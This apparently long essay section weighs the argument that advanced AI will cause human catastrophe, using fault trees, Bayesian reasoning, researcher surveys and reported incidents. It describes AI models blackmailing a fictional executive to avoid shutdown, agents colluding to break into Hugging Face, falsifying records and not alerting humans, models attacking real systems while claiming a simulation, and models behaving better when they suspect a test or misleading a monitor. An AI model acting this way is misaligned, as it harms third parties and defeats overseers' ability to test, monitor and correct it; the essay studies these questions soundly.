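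Parables and thought experiments are not meant as accounts of past events. The paperclip maximizer is a useful counterexample to the claim that only a hateful machine would kill people, but it doesn't show how often an indifferent one would. Barnett and colleagues complain that nearly every chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opens with an allegory or is itself a story, and that the book never lays out its premises clearly. This is a fair complaint about a book that claims near-certainty. A parable can make a premise easy to understand, but readers can't ask for evidence of a premise until they know what it is.

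### Fault trees

Engineers who must prevent rare disasters draw fault trees. They put the disaster at the top and work down through the failures that could cause it, joining failures with AND if all of them must happen and with OR if any one is enough. The tree shows where to multiply the probabilities of premises that must all hold and where to add the probabilities of alternative routes.

Commercial aircraft designers aim to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion flight-hours, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026). Nobody can test this directly, since a single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years. But engineers can test parts and use a fault tree to combine their failure rates. If an aircraft has three hydraulic systems, and each independently fails once in 1,000 hours, all three should fail in the same hour about once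 in a billion hours.

That calculation requires the failures to be independent. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. More than 100 people died in the crash landing. A fault tree that listed the systems separately would have missed the single event that disabled all of them.

Several researchers have drawn similar trees for AI, including Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum in 2016. A recent example comes from Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, who asks what would have to happen for a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe within minutes or weeks:

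1. Someone creates a superintelligent agent;
2. AND it already knows enough to cause the catastrophe, OR it doesn't but can learn the rest quickly;
3. AND it quickly turns that knowledge into control of dangerous systems;
4. AND its knowledge and control together are enough for a catastrophe;
5. AND it promptly misuses them.

If every condition has a 50% chance, including each of the two ways to meet the second, then the second condition has a 75% chance (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) and the whole tree gives about 4.7%. Luuk argues that learning would be slow wherever it requires physical experiments, however intelligent the AI is. If that rules out fast learning altogether, the total falls only to 3.1%, because an AI that already knows enough doesn't need to experiment. Winning the argument about experiments would therefore reduce the estimate by only a third, which would be hard to see in an ordinary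 debate without the tree.

However, the 50% figures are invented, and nobody has better ones. Navaie writes that alignment lacks the accident statistics, well-defined ways of failing and stable conditions that make aviation's target meaningful. Unlike a hydraulic pump, an AI might also behave well because it detects a test. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the same few factors for every kind of AI disaster, because different routes to disaster depend on different factors.

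### A chain of reasoning or a worldview?

In 2023, Pinker made an objection that applies to most of these methods. In an email exchange with Hanania, quoted by Marginal Revolution, he wrote that the argument for doom "exponentiates our ignorance with each link" in its chain. He also accused its supporters of ignoring "countless messy and unanticipatable nuisances", and of drawing on "the theater of the imagination" and nothing from the history of technology or sociology.

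Pinker is right that a long chain of doubtful links makes a weak argument. The nuisances he mentions are a serious problem for any scenario in which an AI's complicated plan must work at every stage. They are less of a problem for the general claim, because an AI could change its plan when something went wrong, and because nuisances also interfere with the people trying to stop it. Ignorance about each link should move an estimate away from both 0 and 100 percent. Someone who says the risk is negligible needs good evidence that at least one link will almost certainly fail, and the length of the chain isn't good evidence when there are only four links.

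The journalist Sigal Samuel, who trained in philosophy, makes a different objection in Vox's *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. She read the doomers, then the people who think AI is a normal technology to which society can adapt. Each side seemed compelling in turn, but she could hardly hold both views in mind at once, as with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. She concluded that each side has a worldview, whose assumptions, interpretations of evidence, methods of prediction and values support one another. Someone looking at the whole story from the outside may not notice that one part is faulty.

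The headline goes too far, because a worldview can contain an argument. Samuel herself proposes to "pick the story apart", which means examining its claims one by one. The argument also doesn't need some of the parts she describes. Yudkowsky told her that he eventually wants superintelligence because he sees no other way for people to settle the galaxies, but people can object to human extinction without sharing that hope.

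Samuel's observation helps to explain why estimates differ so much. People don't judge the four steps independently. Someone who thinks that intelligence brings great power and that training shapes motives poorly will give high figures for several steps at once. Someone with the same evidence who expects institutions to adapt will give low ones. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* likewise suggests that the gap between "medium" and "extremely high" estimates matters mainly as a sign that people have different background models, which they should try to make explicit.

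Worldviews also change the arithmetic for anyone undecided between them. Suppose that catastrophe requires four steps, each with a 90% chance if the doomers' view of AI is right and a 10% chance if the other view is right, and that a reader gives each view even odds. The reader would then give each step a 50% chance, and multiplying the four gives 6%. But the correct total is about 33%, the average of 66% under the doomers' view and nearly zero under the other. Multiplying the reader's figures gives the wrong total because each step that came true would be evidence for the doomers' view and would make the next step more likely. The reader's main task is therefore to decide how likely each worldview is to be right, and estimating the steps separately hides this.

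### Judging a danger that can happen only once

Doomers reply to complaints that their reasoning is abstract by arguing that if a catastrophe can happen only once, people have to judge it before it happens or not at all. Navaie makes a similar point about research, which can't ethically "test to failure" when failure could destroy a civilization. A lack of past cases isn't reassuring in itself, because no species could find its own extinction in the historical record.

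The reply justifies taking the question seriously, but it applies equally to any imaginable disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what readers would think if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. Readers would want to see the evidence, and they should also want evidence for forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

Some people doubt that a meaningful probability of AI catastrophe exists. *AI Doom Is Radically Uncertain* (Prassas, 2026) cites the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1937 contrasted roulette, where anyone can calculate the odds, with matters such as the prospect of a European war, where he saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability. "We simply do not know," he wrote. But war came two years later, and governments that had begun to rearm were glad they had, although nobody could have calculated the odds. Uncertainty of this kind may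 rule out a precise figure without making it sensible to ignore the danger.

Other fields do judge catastrophes in advance, and asteroid impact is the clearest success. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often much larger ones occur. An asteroid about 50 meters across hits the Earth roughly once in a thousand years, and one a kilometer across roughly once in half a million. Scientists can then use physics to calculate the energy of an impact, and estimate how much energy would cause a global disaster. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* adds that enough data will bring two people into agreement about asteroids even if their initial guesses were very different. It argues that no comparable data would do this for people who start with different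 pictures of AI.

Nuclear winter is less settled, so it may be a better comparison. In 1983 a team including the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause a severe freeze. Nobody has seen this happen, but scientists can check parts of the theory. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, they correctly predicted that its haze would cool the planet by about half a degree. Sagan also warned that year that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might damage harvests in southern Asia, but he was wrong because most of the smoke stayed low in the atmosphere. In 2017 the Sun heated smoke from Canadian wildfires and lifted it into the stratosphere, a process much like the one nuclear winter models depend on. Researchers still disagree about how much soot a war would produce and how high it would rise, but they agree on the physics and on which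 measurements would help.

Even predictions based on tested physics can be wrong when someone overlooks a mechanism. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion could not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. Nine years later, designers expected an American hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction.

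People reasoning about AI have no equivalent of the physics used in these cases. The steady improvement of models supports the premise that people will build superintelligence, but it isn't evidence about what a superintelligence would want. Turner's theorem about power is precise, but it concerns ideal agents with randomly assigned goals. Evidence from smaller harms may be the most promising substitute. Harford describes a forecasting project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, that covers disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. He suggests that the smaller losses, which people can observe, might provide evidence about the larger risks.

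Small asteroid impacts can be used to estimate the risk of large ones because small and large rocks obey the same laws. Small AI accidents often happen because a system is incompetent, whereas a takeover would require great competence, so even a thousand such accidents may be little help in estimating the risk of a takeover. A weak AI that wanted power would also have good reason not to try for it. The closest equivalent to a small asteroid would be a model that deceives the people testing it, or resists being shut down, where it can't do much damage.

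## Can the view be tested on the AI systems that exist?

Since 2025, researchers have recorded AI models blackmailing a fictional executive in staged tests and breaking into real companies' computers during tests that went wrong. Doomers treat these cases as early signs of what they fear. Critics answer that doomers would be just as afraid if every model had behaved perfectly, so the cases can't really support their view.

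In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues argued that the theory in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could count against it. They want a theory of how training shapes motives that predicts something about the models people already use, and don't demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce an unfriendly superintelligence. Millions of people talk to AI every day, often in situations its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch a model plotting to kill everyone.

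Yudkowsky and Soares discount this evidence because companies train models repeatedly until they sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone could explain away any kindness this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes that idea seriously without specific evidence. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody trained the coworker to bring cookies, but it does raise the question of how much weight to give good behavior.

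### How much should good behavior count?

Bayes' rule gives the standard answer:

odds after = odds before × *P*(observation | view right) / *P*(observation | view wrong)

If friendly chatbots are equally likely whether the doomers are right or wrong, the fraction equals 1 and we learn nothing from the chatbots' friendliness. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to claiming this. But in an online appendix they list six kinds of bad behavior, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, as support for their theory.

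If misbehavior in today's AI models counts as evidence for the doomer theory, good behavior must count as evidence against it, though it can be weaker evidence. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reader thinks the theory is 50% likely to be right, and that serious misbehavior has a 30% chance of appearing in this year's models if the theory is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. The reader should raise the estimate to 75% if misbehavior appears and lower it to about 44% if it doesn't. The second change is smaller because good behavior is likely whether or not the theory is right.

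The main reply to the charge is that some dangers may not appear, or may be trivially easy to counter, until models become very capable. A model that can't work out how to deceive its trainers won't do so, whatever its goals. A commenter who made this reply on the forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues added that when researchers do demonstrate a danger in today's models, critics dismiss the demonstration as artificial.

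This reply is reasonable, but if deception depends on ability, it should become more common or more sophisticated as models improve, unless developers get better at preventing it. Doomers would deserve the charge if they kept moving the threshold to just beyond the latest model.

The doomers' predictions also differ from those of some rivals but not others. Doomers expected companies to build AI agents, and the spread of agents is evidence against people who expected AI to remain a passive tool. But Barnett and his colleagues also expect powerful agents, so they and the doomers may predict much the same things until quite late. Evidence about models' motives is therefore more useful for deciding between them than further evidence of models' abilities.

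### Would people get only one try?

Yudkowsky and Soares say the central difficulty of alignment is a gap between "before and after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, so engineers can test ideas and correct mistakes. After it, an attempt to kill everyone would succeed. Engineers therefore have to find fixes while the AI is weak, and those fixes have to work on the first try once it is strong.

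Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They write that Microsoft would be hard to switch off but couldn't take over the world, and that AI will pass through the same middle range. They also imagine people using genetic engineering to make each generation cleverer. This might eventually produce humans who could easily defeat everyone else, but people would have many intermediate generations in which to notice problems. They say that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

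Yudkowsky and Soares answer an objection of this kind with a story about people who try to enslave young dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, they will eventually be large enough to act together and burn their owners to death. Barnett's team objects that, because dragons don't exist, nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer.

Slow growth helps with faults that appear early. OpenAI could patch rude or useless answers because users complained about them. It would be much harder to patch a tendency that appears only when an AI has a real chance of taking control, because no earlier model would have had that chance.

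Suppose a training method leaves 20 separate faults in a model, and each has a 90% chance of showing up while the model is still weak. The chance that all 20 show up in time is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. If each has a 99% chance, the figure is 82%. Not every hidden fault would be fatal, and finding one may reveal another, but the example shows why people who agree that AI will improve gradually can disagree about whether they will get enough warning.

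The length of time spent in the middle range also matters. Microsoft has been there for decades, watched by courts and by competitors whose staff are as clever as its own. An AI model might be there for only months before its developer replaced it with a stronger one.

### Staged tests and the lesson of the chimpanzees

The best-known experiments on models' motives come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The researchers gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email. In the main scenario, a model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The model could send emails without anyone's approval.

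Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and most of the models were willing to cancel the call for help. Anthropic admitted this setup was extremely contrived and said it had seen no such behavior in real use.

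Two variations are more informative than the headline figures. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the models consistently behaved well. So the blackmail was a response to the situation, as instrumental convergence would predict. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. If those statements reflected what drove its behavior, a recognizable test makes a model seem safer than it is.

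A few weeks later, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, criticized such studies in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). They compared the studies to 1970s experiments that seemed to show apes learning sign language. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of those experiments, later studied videos of his chimpanzee Nim and concluded that Nim was largely copying his teachers.

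Summerfield and his colleagues thought research on "scheming" AI was repeating three mistakes. It relied too much on striking anecdotes, described machines in terms of human beliefs and desires, and lacked a clear theory of what scheming is. They wanted proper comparison conditions and warned that a model may simply be following cues in its instructions.

Anthropic's study holds up fairly well against some of this, because it measured rates across many models and had comparison conditions. But it can't show how often a model would meet such a situation outside a laboratory. Using the secret is also the obvious next step in a story that contains one secret and one deadline, so a model trained on fiction might be completing the plot. That would still be dangerous if the model had a real email account, but it would be weak evidence of a lasting wish to survive.

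### The break-in at Hugging Face

An unscripted case occurred in July 2026. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the exercises can't be solved that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but on 8 July an agent that was stuck on an impossible exercise left a message in a shared software store asking for help, and other agents found it.

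OpenAI later gave two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research six days at its offices and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest ran on the already public GPT-5.6 Sol.

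The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how they would be scored, not for any grand purpose. Within hours they had found a way to work out the hidden code for any exercise, which was all they needed for full marks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the code. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, while 89 also wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help their fellow agents. OpenAI wasn't actually using a scorer that checked their methods.

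Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their instructions, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data because the email would be manipulative, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. But such doubts rarely changed much. "[T]ask impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", one agent wrote. A search of the records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

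The agents also falsified parts of at least 7% of the records. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this technique. The agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to fool the scorer, and seldom people, although the same technique could fool either.

Because of instrumental convergence, doomers expect an agent to protect its own chance of success, but many of these agents risked or gave up theirs to gather information for the others. This selfless cooperation is hardly reassuring, because it makes Karnofsky's assumption that many copies of an AI would work together more believable, at least for models from one company. However, OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances, which may explain the behavior.

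The other detail bears on the hope that developers will learn from mistakes. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorized message boards during training in May. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, replaced the affected system on 6 July, which erased the messages, and allowed the experiments to restart the next day. The company had the early warning and the chance to correct the problem that Barnett and his colleagues expected, but the agents were talking again by the evening of 8 July, about a day after the restart.

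The investigation has limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators weren't asked how training had produced the behavior or whether the agents would have done something worse. They also had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze most of it. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it studied.

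### Attacks during tests of Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. All four happened during hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for similar cases and found no others as serious.

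The models reacted differently to signs that the world outside was real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, because the company had the same name as the fictional target.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and decided that it was in a complete replica. It stopped when it realized its mistake.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation.

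Anthropic said in July that these were closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe everything was simulated. It later withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

It had changed its mind partly because of an experiment. Researchers edited the evidence in front of Mythos 5 and restarted it from various points in the record. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. The researchers also showed individual pieces of the same evidence, without the earlier context, to separate copies of the model, and these were much more likely to recognize a real system. Summerfield and his colleagues had asked for this sort of comparison, and it suggests that the model was interpreting the evidence in whatever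 way allowed it to continue.

Anthropic called this "biased reasoning", and described the willingness to risk harm for a task as "recklessness". It found no sign that Claude had goals beyond the exercise, tried to hide what it had done, or worked with other agents. Anthropic also restarted the internal research model, which kept attacking in most of those runs, so its decision to stop may have been due to chance.

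A similar incident happened at the UK institute in July. AISI's *Incident Report* counted unauthorized actions against real people or organizations in ten of 122 runs of one exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said this caused no real-world harm. Its testers had deliberately allowed internet access, but they have since stopped doing so.

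In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but the team found similar results in models from other companies.

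These incidents answer the complaint that researchers had only seen misbehavior in invented stories. El Louadi's claim in November 2025 that nobody had observed "autonomous strategic awareness" in AI also looks dated. He took models' flattery of users as a sign that they defer too much to people. But agents that organized a campaign over several days, assigned one another work and planned around a scorer they had only read about surely had some of the awareness he found missing. He can still say that nobody has observed a lethal and unfixable case of misalignment.

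But in each incident, people had told the models to hack something, usually with safety filters switched off. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what models will do under pressure than of how often they will do it.

### Alien goals, human faults or recklessness?

The incidents show little sign of the strange, unpredictable preferences that Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce. Investigators found no model using its access for a private project. The models were trying to pass a test, which anyone who knew how companies train them could have guessed.

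The incidents do support the more modest claim that models learn something other than what their makers meant. OpenAI wanted agents to find a particular kind of weakness, but agents that already had the answer and spent days trying to make it look legitimate were pursuing a passing score. Doomers expect training to go wrong in this way, with models learning to seem to have done a task instead of doing it.

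Barnett and his colleagues also make a good case that the bad behavior of AI models looks human. People, too, find excuses for what they want to do, go along with a group and tell themselves that an exercise isn't real. It isn't clear how reassuring this is. A person with ordinary faults usually can't call on 700 colleagues to join a burglary within hours and work through the night. Also, a model that learned to write from human text will probably describe its behavior in human terms, whatever causes it.

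Recklessness fits the evidence best. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as a model pursuing a goal after "its own reasoning had flagged a problem". Many of these agents also had exercises they couldn't solve within the rules. In another example, which AISI reported in July, it had accidentally given a model an impossible exercise, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

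This reading supports the doomers' claim about instrumental convergence more than they sometimes say, because the agents acquired passwords, internet access and control of other people's computers to achieve a dull goal that nobody would call evil. It gives less support to their prediction of a takeover. A reckless agent with a limited task has less reason to take over the world than one with an open-ended goal, and its faults are easier to see. Whether recklessness could become catastrophic depends on how large a task people give such an agent and how much harm it will do to finish.

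### Are newer models safer or better at recognizing tests?

After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulation with a similar flaw. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action there about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30%. Anthropic also found that extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test that the training had not included.

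A later model did better still. "Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior" (Help Net Security, November 2026) reported that Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in only 3.1%. This is the best evidence for Barnett and his colleagues, because a company saw a serious fault and greatly reduced it within months, in a model that was also more capable.

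The improvement isn't universal. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

It's also unclear why Claude's behavior improved. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagreed in October about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognized tests.

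The difficulty is easy to put into numbers. Let *s* be the share of tests in which a model suspects a test. The rate of misbehavior that researchers measure is then

measured rate = *s* × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − *s*) × (rate when not suspicious)

Suppose the measured rate of misbehavior is 3% and the model is suspicious in 96% of runs (both figures are invented). If it misbehaves equally often either way, its rate when it isn't suspicious is also 3%. But if it misbehaves only when it isn't suspicious, all the misbehavior falls in the other 4% of runs, and its rate in those is 75%. The measured rate alone can't distinguish a safe model from a very dangerous one. Researchers can compare the two groups of runs directly, but 4% of a small experiment may be only a handful of runs.

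Suspicion doesn't always improve behavior, either. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive less often when it said it was in a test, but in Anthropic's 2026 simulation, the newer models did harm only after stating that nothing around them was real. Suspicion may therefore keep a bad tendency from showing in one test and give the model an excuse to act on it in another. Järviniemi and his colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation.

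Biased reasoning can mislead automated monitors as well as researchers. Anthropic tested a new monitor on the records of its incidents. The monitor reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning misled it into treating the systems as simulated. Other safeguards would have caught or blocked the attack.

### How have the predictions in *AI 2027* fared?

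Barnett and his colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of never making clear predictions in advance. That charge doesn't apply to *AI 2027*, which in April 2025 gave dates and figures for its scenario.

AI 2027 predicted somewhat faster early progress than occurred. It forecast that AI agents would score 85% by the middle of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software problems. The best models scored about 75% that August and did not pass 80% until November. When the team graded its own forecasts for 2025, it concluded that measurable progress had been very roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule.

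In the scenario, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, this would take about 35 months and happen in early 2028. A delay of about a year is a modest error for a forecast that many people considered absurd. But the most dramatic predictions, in which AI takes over its own development and then deceives everyone, are for 2027 and later, so nobody can check them yet.

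The scenario seems to have placed serious misbehavior too late. In its version of late 2025, the leading company's model flatters researchers and hides a failure in a few staged demonstrations, but causes no extreme incidents in ordinary use. Escape first becomes a worry in January 2027. In reality, hundreds of agents had attacked an outside company by July 2026.

The real agents were therefore worse behaved and less careful than the fictional ones. They left a huge record of what they were doing, and politicians were soon discussing it. This counts against a story in which misalignment stays hidden until it's too late, though a later, more capable model might hide its behavior better.

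The team's record supports its judgment about how quickly AI improves, which concerns the first step of the argument for doom. It provides very little evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill anyone.

### Observations that would count for and against the view

The evidence so far suggests some tests that doomers and critics could agree on before seeing the results. None would be decisive alone.

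| Subject | Would count for the view | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Models pursue the same unrequested goal across unrelated tasks | Harmful acts remain limited to finishing assigned tasks, and become rarer |
| Suspicion of tests | Models behave worse when they have good reason to think nobody is checking | Models behave equally well whether or not they suspect a test |
| Fixes | Fixes that worked on weak models fail on stronger ones | The same fixes keep working over several much more capable generations |
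| Shutdown | Agents evade shutdown even when no task depends on their staying on | Agents with an easy way to avoid shutdown accept it |
| Other AIs | Models from rival companies work together against their operators | Models report one another's misconduct to people |
| Internal evidence | Researchers find plans inside a model that its written reasoning leaves out | What they find inside matches the reasoning and the intended goals |

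The results so far are mixed. The models' goals stayed within their tasks, which favors the critics. The Hugging Face agents worked together and none told a human, which favors the doomers, although all the agents came from one company. The lower rate of harmful actions in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 favors the critics if it also holds when the models don't suspect a test.

Most of the evidence in this table cannot test one version of the doomers' view. In that version, an AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, so its behavior would look the same as sincere good behavior for as long as testing was safe. Testing for this would require looking inside the model. Anthropic tried this with the Mythos 5 record by examining the network's activity while the model wrote that everything was simulated. It found weak signs that in some cases the model's statements were more confident than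 its internal state, or inconsistent with it. A method that could firmly establish such mismatches would do more to settle the dispute than another year of observing models' behavior.

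## What are the estimates of the probability of doom worth?

Doomers and their critics often sum up their views as a p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe, however they define that. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined the term in 2009, in a comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI. It remained shorthand among insiders, and partly a dark joke, until OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and reporters began asking famous researchers for their p(doom).

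### What is it a probability of?

A p(doom) is unclear unless the person giving it explains what counts as doom, by when it would happen, and what efforts to prevent it are assumed. Most published figures leave out at least one of these. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives estimates from three researchers: Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei. The people usually cited as the extremes are Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, at the low end and Eliezer Yudkowsky at the high end.

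| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun (2024) | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity, which he considers less likely than an asteroid doing so | None given |
| Hubinger (2026) | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Bengio (2023) | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None given |
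| Irving (2026) | About 50% | Human extinction | If people create superintelligence |
| Williams (2026) | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Yudkowsky | Above 95% | Everyone dies | In his book, if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods |

Some of the disagreement in the middle of the table may not be real. Amodei's description covers disasters that most people survive, so he could accept Hubinger's figure for extinction without changing his own. Williams's 70% assumes that governments do nothing. If he thought they had an even chance of acting, and that acting would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%.

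Bengio gave AI a 50% chance of reaching human level within a decade, and a somewhat higher chance that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. The second figure includes deliberate misuse, which the narrower doomer argument leaves out. LeCun's comparison with an asteroid strike is also hard to interpret. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives about once in 100 million years, so the chance in any one century is about one in a million, a hundred times lower than 0.01%.

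The same person can also have several estimates. Alexander quotes Paul Christiano as giving a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. In a 2023 post, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at a little over 20%, the chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI at about 20%, and the chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly messed up its future at nearly 50%. Quoting the 50% as his estimate of extinction therefore more than doubles it. By September 2026, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He gave no number, but he did specify the outcome he feared and its rough timing.

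Hinton usually puts the probability at 10 to 20%. In 2024 he told METR that his own impression was above 50%, and that he lowered it because other people think the risk is smaller. On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in 2025 he said the 10 to 20% was "just gut". It is reasonable for one person to adjust for what others think, but if many experts do, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each estimate partly reflects the others.

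### Surveys of AI researchers

In a survey, at least, many people answer the same question. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which since 2016 has questioned researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. Each participant received one of three questions about extinction.

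The first question was how likely future progress in AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The second specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and the third limited the first to the next 100 years. The 1,321 researchers who answered the first question gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

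The median answer to the second question was 10%, twice as high, although the question covered a narrower event. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so a consistent person would rate the narrower event no more likely than the broader one. Different researchers answered each version, and their answers bunched at round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a small change in opinion could double the median. But the result also resembles Tversky and Kahneman's flood experiment, in which naming a cause made the outcome seem more likely.

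In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the method by pointing out that every participant who finished the survey also answered a more general question about "extremely bad" outcomes, and that the four questions all produced medians of 5% or 10%. This is a good reply to the objection that a single odd phrase created the whole result. The difference between 5% and 10% is also small compared with the differences between individual researchers.

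In the 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published in 2026 and introduces in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, over half the participants gave at least a 10% chance to such an outcome. Alexander reports that 72% also wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* shows that the share giving at least 10% in 2023 already ranged from about 41% to 51%, depending on the version of the question. The apparent doubling of the median since then, to 10% or more, is therefore a rise in opinion only if the same version got a higher answer. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey by another team, in which the median researcher gave a 2% chance to human-level AI being "extremely bad".

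Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to the way the 2023 survey framed the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, found that framing can greatly change the answers. In a survey of the American public, people who filled in a percentage typically gave extinction a few percent, while those who filled in "one in ___", beside examples of rare events, typically gave it less than one in a million. They may have had no particular number in mind until they were asked. The same may be true of many AI researchers, though they have thought about the subject more.

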